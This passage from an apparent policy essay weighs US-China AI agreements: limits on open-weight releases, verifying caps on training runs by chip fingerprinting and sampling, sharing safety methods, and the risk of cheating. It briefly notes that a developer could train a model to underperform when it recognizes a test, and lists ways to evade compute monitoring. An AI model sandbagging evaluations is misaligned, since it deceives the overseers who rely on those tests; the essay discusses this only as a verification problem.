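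A developer could still train a model to do badly when it recognizes a test, or publish a harmless model with instructions for restoring its missing capabilities. It could also release a stronger model through a subsidiary in a third country. A government could knowingly let someone "leak" the weights. Repeated leaks of the best models would reveal that it was allowing them, but a single leak might not.

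Beijing would give up something it values, because open models spread Chinese technology abroad, and the draft export ban exempts them. Washington would have to apply the rule to American open models too, including any from the national program the House committees want. Both governments would gain protection from people outside the deal, such as North Korean and Iranian hackers, because a rule they both kept would limit what anyone could download.

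#### Limits on training

An agreement to cap the size of training runs, or to require inspection of runs above a certain number of operations, would be the hardest to verify. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary halt because, they argue, without verification each side would fear that the other was continuing in secret and would therefore continue too.

The main difficulty in verifying an agreement is that the forbidden activity uses the same chips as the permitted one. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory, and Soviet inspectors beside an American one in Utah, to look for banned missiles. But an inspector at a data center sees identical racks of chips whether they are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a very large model.

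In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist then at Harvard, proposed a way to check whether AI chips had been used for a forbidden training run. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights it was working on. The company would give inspectors the data and code it said it had used. The inspectors would then repeat a short stretch of the training on a computer they trusted and check that the fingerprints matched. They would not need to examine every chip. If 1% of the chips at a site had worked on a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

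Companies would object to showing inspectors their data. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could do the inspecting inside the building and report only whether the site was following the rules. They call the idea speculative. Both governments would also have to trust the inspecting system, which would be a tempting target for hackers.

Sampling works only on chips that inspectors know about. About 32,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, and smugglers may already have moved more than that many. A government could also divide a training run among several sites, each below the limit, or train on another model's answers. If the number of operations needed for a given result halves each year, then after three years a run within a fixed limit could match one that now takes eight times as many operations. An agreement would need a falling limit, full records of where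 advanced chips go, and the right to inspect suspicious sites, including military ones, at short notice. Neither president has said anything to suggest he would accept this.

### Leaks and cheating

Some American officials fear that Chinese participants would use safety talks to learn how to build better AI. The risk depends on what the talks cover. Sharing a form for reporting accidents would not help anyone train a model. Sharing advice on containing AI agents is nearly as harmless, and it would make a Chinese agent less likely to reach an American hospital's computers. Methods for drawing out a model's full hacking ability are riskier to share, because someone who wants that ability can use them too. Negotiators could leave those methods out, or share only the ones that testers have already published.

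The United States has deliberately shared safety ideas with a rival before. In 1962 an American official publicly described the coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would install its own. The locks did not make Soviet bombs more powerful. The United States would also learn from talks with China, perhaps more than China would, because it can see so little of what Chinese labs do in private. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that dialogue could help each government understand the risks, although he thought September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow.

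The other common objection is that Beijing will sign an agreement and then cheat. In 2015 Xi promised President Obama that China would not hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security firms saw fewer such attacks for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. Chinese developers also did not keep their Seoul commitments, but this is a weaker example because some developers from other countries did no better.

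The harm from Beijing breaking an agreement depends on what Washington gives up in return. If Beijing stays silent about an accident, the United States has lost only the few salaries it spent on the incident channel, and American victims are no worse off than they would have been without it. If Beijing secretly ignores a training limit that American labs obey, it narrows the American lead, but the gap in computing power gives the United States some time to detect the violation. At the 16 to 1 ratio estimated earlier, a training run that takes a leading American lab three months would occupy all of a leading Chinese lab's chips for four years. That margin will shrink if Huawei's chip production grows or smuggling continues.

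Chinese officials have reason to ask whether Washington will comply. Trump's position went from leaving AI alone to joint guardrails in under two months, and he announced new chip limits in between. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, his party lost both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and the economist Guo Shan thinks this leaves him less room to deliver on his promises. The trade truce behind the friendlier tone runs only until 10 January 2027. An incident channel needs no vote in Congress and could keep running after the truce ends if both governments appoint someone to answer it.
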